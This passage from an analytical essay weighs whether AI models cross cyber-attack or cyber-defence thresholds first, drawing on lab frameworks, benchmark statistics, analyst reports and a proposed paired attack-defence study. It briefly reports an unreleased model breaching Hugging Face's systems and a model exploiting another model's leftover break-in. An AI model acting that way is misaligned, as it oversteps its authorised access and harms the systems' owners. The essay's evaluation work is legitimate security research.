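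OpenAI acted on the weaker statement. It imposed its strictest security on work with Astra, and many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a different unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

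Acting early on a possible danger makes sense, but a security team would want evidence that a model is reliable before giving it a night shift. The two thresholds therefore need different amounts of testing. Suppose the attack threshold is a 30% success rate and the defence threshold is a 95% catch rate. Nine failures in a row would show with 95% confidence that a model is below the attack threshold. Showing with the same confidence that a model is above the defence threshold would take 59 different intrusions, all caught, and ExCyTIn-Bench has only eight.

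When there are too few tests, a cautious company will treat the attack threshold as crossed, while a cautious customer will treat the defence threshold as not crossed. The attack threshold would therefore be recorded as crossed first even if the model were equally good at both.

The public evidence on the attack side can also be thin. When OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models might reach High, the figures it gave were scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). A large rise on these puzzles is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that a model can break into a defended company.

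### Why 30% can beat 95%

Equal accuracy means different things for an attacker and a defender. An attacker who succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent tries. A defender who catches 95% of intrusions has a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row. If *p* is the success rate on one attempt, the attacker's chance of getting in at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, while the defender's chance of stopping *n* intrusions is *p*ⁿ.

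| Success rate on one attempt | Attacker gets in at least once in 10 tries | Defender stops all of 20 intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Practically never |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 36% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.85% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

This defender needs a 99.85% success rate to be as likely to succeed overall as the attacker with a 30% rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of four hours on both offensive and defensive tasks would be a dangerous attacker but, on its own, a poor defender.

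The choice of success rate can even determine which threshold comes first. Suppose a model family's attack and defence skills are identical, and the time horizon for both doubles every 5.7 months. Somebody then sets the attack threshold at 30% success on a four-hour task and the defence threshold at 95% on a four-hour task. If the success curve has the form used in the time-horizon studies, the delay between the two crossings is

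(*D*/*a*) × log₂(odds at 95% / odds at 30%)

where *D* is the doubling time and *a* is the steepness of the curve. The odds are 19 and about 0.43, so with a steepness of 1 the delay is about 31 months, and with a steepness of 2 it is about 16. All of that comes from the two success rates.

The 97% figure depends on the generous assumption that tries are independent. A 30% success rate might mean that a model can always break into three targets in ten and never into the other seven. In that case, the chance of breaking into a single target stays at 30% even after ten tries, though trying ten different targets still gives a 97% chance of breaking into at least one. Failed attempts can also get an intruder noticed and shut out. If half of them do, the chance of getting in within ten tries falls to 46%.

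The saying that "attackers need only succeed once" describes the break-in better than what follows, because the odds can favour the defender once the intruder is inside the network. The furniture retailer's intruder logged in to a dozen machines over a week. A detector that notices each login only 30% of the time would have a 99% chance of noticing at least one of the twelve if the misses were independent. They might not be, since a detector that treats logins with the administrator's password as legitimate could miss all twelve. It would also have to notice the intruder before the customer records were gone, without burying the analysts in false alarms.

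### Why analysts expect attackers to gain more

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, argue that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. For each step of an attack and of a defence, they collected research papers, reports of real use and benchmark results, and rated AI's effect on a four-level scale. They concluded that AI has affected offence more than defence.

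The uneven coverage also affects this part of their case. Their lowest rating means they found no demonstrated effect, so an unstudied step gets the same rating as one where AI fails. They gave that rating to writing and installing repairs, which share a row, although they also cite research on AI-written patches and a real fix to the database program SQLite. They found many benchmarks for older defensive tasks such as recognising malware, few for writing repairs and none for installing them. Their main repair benchmark, SWE-bench, consists mostly of ordinary bugs, and testers have since built several benchmarks for repairing security flaws.

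Their evidence on attack had gaps too. They describe the benchmarks as limited outside the exploitation of flaws, particularly for later stages of an attack, such as staying hidden in a network. The models they discuss, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, rarely solved expert-level hacking challenges. These results are now much too old to show which side is ahead.

Most of their argument for the attackers' advantage doesn't depend on benchmarks, though. They argue, for instance, that defensive skills also serve attackers. But attack skills also help defenders, such as when testing patches, so dual use alone doesn't favour either side.

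A better reason is that attackers can tolerate failure, while a defender whose agent installs a faulty patch may take a service offline. Defenders are also slow to install patches. Guo and colleagues cite an average delay of 471 days for hospital systems, during which an attacker can use the published patch to build an exploit.

By contrast, Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, for example by recognising malicious programs that keep changing their code. Three developments could reverse this: the rising cost of running the best models, the automation of entire attacks, and unreliable AI, which hurts cautious users most.

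GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving AISI's hardest range was $168. If a thorough check of one laptop cost the same, checking all three hundred of the retailer's laptops would cost $50,400, while an intruder could stop after paying for one. But much of the retailer's software is the same on every laptop. The software's maker can search the code once and fix a flaw for every customer, which spreads the cost much further than any attacker can. The cost argument is therefore stronger for passwords, settings and the retailer's own web shop than for widely used programs.

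AI has progressed fastest at automating entire attacks. In September 2025, Withers saw only early signs that models could carry out complex operations by themselves. By December 2026, two models had completed every valid run on AISI's hardest range, although nobody was defending it.

Withers treats the outcome as unsettled. The report defines the balance between offence and defence by the resources each side needs to succeed, and Withers expects that balance to vary with the attacker, the defender and the tools. On that definition, a single date on which "AI favours attackers" would be hard to interpret, because AI could leave a hospital with old equipment worse off in the same month that it helps a browser maker.

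Sperisen and colleagues at RAND are more cautious about the direction, because AI may be strengthening defenders too and tests of offence alone leave this out. In their own experiment, an agent solved every hacking challenge for under $20 in total, but the experiment didn't measure how much the same agent would help the people protecting those systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts in the United States, covers offensive and defensive capabilities together in one chapter. This is better than the companies' frameworks, which set a threshold only for offence.

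### When defenders got the model first

Real-world data can show what happens outside benchmarks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the flaws these firms disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model.

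Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and had no access to the model, shifted to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Much of this apparently large gain for defence comes from how the share is calculated. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and if disclosures double while that number stays the same, the share halves without any change in what attackers do.

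The extra disclosures brought no extra exploitation, which is good news because each disclosure also tells attackers where to look. It is less encouraging that exploitation did not fall, as it eventually should if the firms were finding the flaws that attackers were about to use. Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders who search the same software with AI may find different flaws. These early results fit that idea, but they also fit a delay, since the programme was only months old.

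Mosk acknowledges that Anthropic chose the firms, that disclosures don't show how many flaws remain, and that a vendor releasing a fix doesn't mean users installed it. The larger limitation for judging which threshold comes first is that attackers didn't have the model, so the study measures the value of a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, similarly describes a "defender's window" before strong attack capabilities become widely available. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach such capabilities during 2027, so this head start may be short.

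### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of the evidence is that AI reaches attack thresholds first. The fairest check is to compare attack and defence thresholds that require similar independence. For attack, OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws without help, and Astra had reached it by early September 2026. The closest match for defence is unaided threat hunting in Simbian's test, where the best model of April 2026 passed on only 5 of 13 attack tactics.

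Defence came first on this pair only if some model released between April and early September passed all 13 and nobody published the result. That is possible, since models improve quickly and few people run the test, but it seems unlikely, so attack probably came first, by an unknown margin.

On other pairs of tasks, AI reaches the defensive threshold first. In BountyBench's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 in the Codex harness patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 47.5% of the same flaws. If the threshold for both tasks were 80%, that agent would have crossed only the defensive one. A stricter patching test might remove the lead, but the example is enough to refute the claim that AI always reaches attack thresholds first.

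Today's evidence can't show whether AI will reach a given skill level first in attack or defence, because hardly anyone has timed defensive tasks. For unsupervised work, though, there is good reason to expect attack to come first even if the underlying skills are equal, because defenders need high reliability before they can leave a model unsupervised and attackers don't.

Uncertainty about the order also shouldn't reassure anyone. An official deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether it can attack, and the evidence on that is much better than the evidence on defence. The order matters more for other decisions, such as whether to give defenders early access and how long they need it.

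### A study that could settle the order

A study could avoid most of these problems by having people and AI models attack and defend the same networks. Testers would run four kinds of match, with people or an AI on each side, and record how often the attacker reaches the target. The numbers below are invented.

| | Human defenders | AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | 40% | 25% |
| AI attacker | 70% | 55% |

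In this example, AI raises the attackers' success by 30 points when only they have it and lowers their success by 15 points when only the defenders have it. When both sides have AI, the attackers' success is still 15 points higher than when only humans compete. The network's difficulty affects all four results, so it doesn't distort the comparison as it does when attack and defence have separate benchmarks.

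The design also gives both sides a threshold with the same meaning. An AI crosses the attack threshold when it does at least as well against human defenders as human attackers do. It crosses the defence threshold when it holds human attackers to 40% or less. In the example, the model has passed both, and only results for earlier models could show which threshold AI crossed first.

Testers would also have to record times. Suppose human attackers need six hours to reach the customer records and human defenders need nine to find and shut out an intruder. The attackers then usually win, however good the defenders' final report is. With human times on both sides, researchers could fit time horizons for attack and defence with the same method. They should also record the resources each success takes, because Withers defines the balance in those terms.

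Weeks of ordinary activity should run on the network, and defenders should be penalized for cutting off a harmless machine, as they are in contests that deduct points for downtime. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The study would therefore need several teams with published experience levels, each playing on more than one network.

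Some of the networks and logs must be private so that no model has been trained on them. Guo and colleagues suggest adapting platforms built for people, such as MITRE's Caldera and IBM's Cyber Range. This would save work, but models might already be familiar with the platforms. A company could instead let testers run models on its records without taking the data away. Testers would also have to restore every network after each run, because RAND's researchers saw one model save time and money by building on a break-in left by another.

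Finally, testers should score every leading model on both offense and defense at the same time and keep some older models in the study. They should also write down the thresholds before the first match, so that nobody can later choose a pair that gives the order they prefer.

Researchers have begun most of these parts separately.

| Part | Who has begun | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tasks | BountyBench, on 40 flaws; CyberArena, in 466 matches | Intrusions through a whole network |
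| Human times | AISI and Lyptus, for attack | Times for defenders on matching tasks |
| Active defenders | CyberArena, with AI on both sides; AISI plans to add them to its ranges | Human teams on both sides |
| Private data | Amazon, from its own incidents | An outside tester and several companies' models |
| Repeated scoring | AISI, for attack; ExCyTIn-Bench, for investigation | The same models on both sides, release after release |

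Cost is probably the main obstacle. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a 30-point difference like the one above takes about 40 matches of each kind, and detecting a 15-point difference takes about 170. Suppose each human side is one person and a match lasts 20 hours, roughly what an expert would need for AISI's range The Last Ones. Detecting the 30-point difference would then take about 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the 15-point difference about 13,600. The latter is nearly seven working years for one person, or $1.4 million at $100 an hour, not including the cost of building the networks. Lyptus had $73,000 for all its work on time horizons. A government institute or an AI company could afford either study. Shorter matches would cut the cost but leave out the slow intrusions that are hardest to catch.

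Even the full study would miss the months that organisations take to install a fix, so researchers would need field data to measure that delay. They could extend Mosk's comparison by recording when users install the patches, which would show whether faster discovery protects anyone before attackers get equally capable models.
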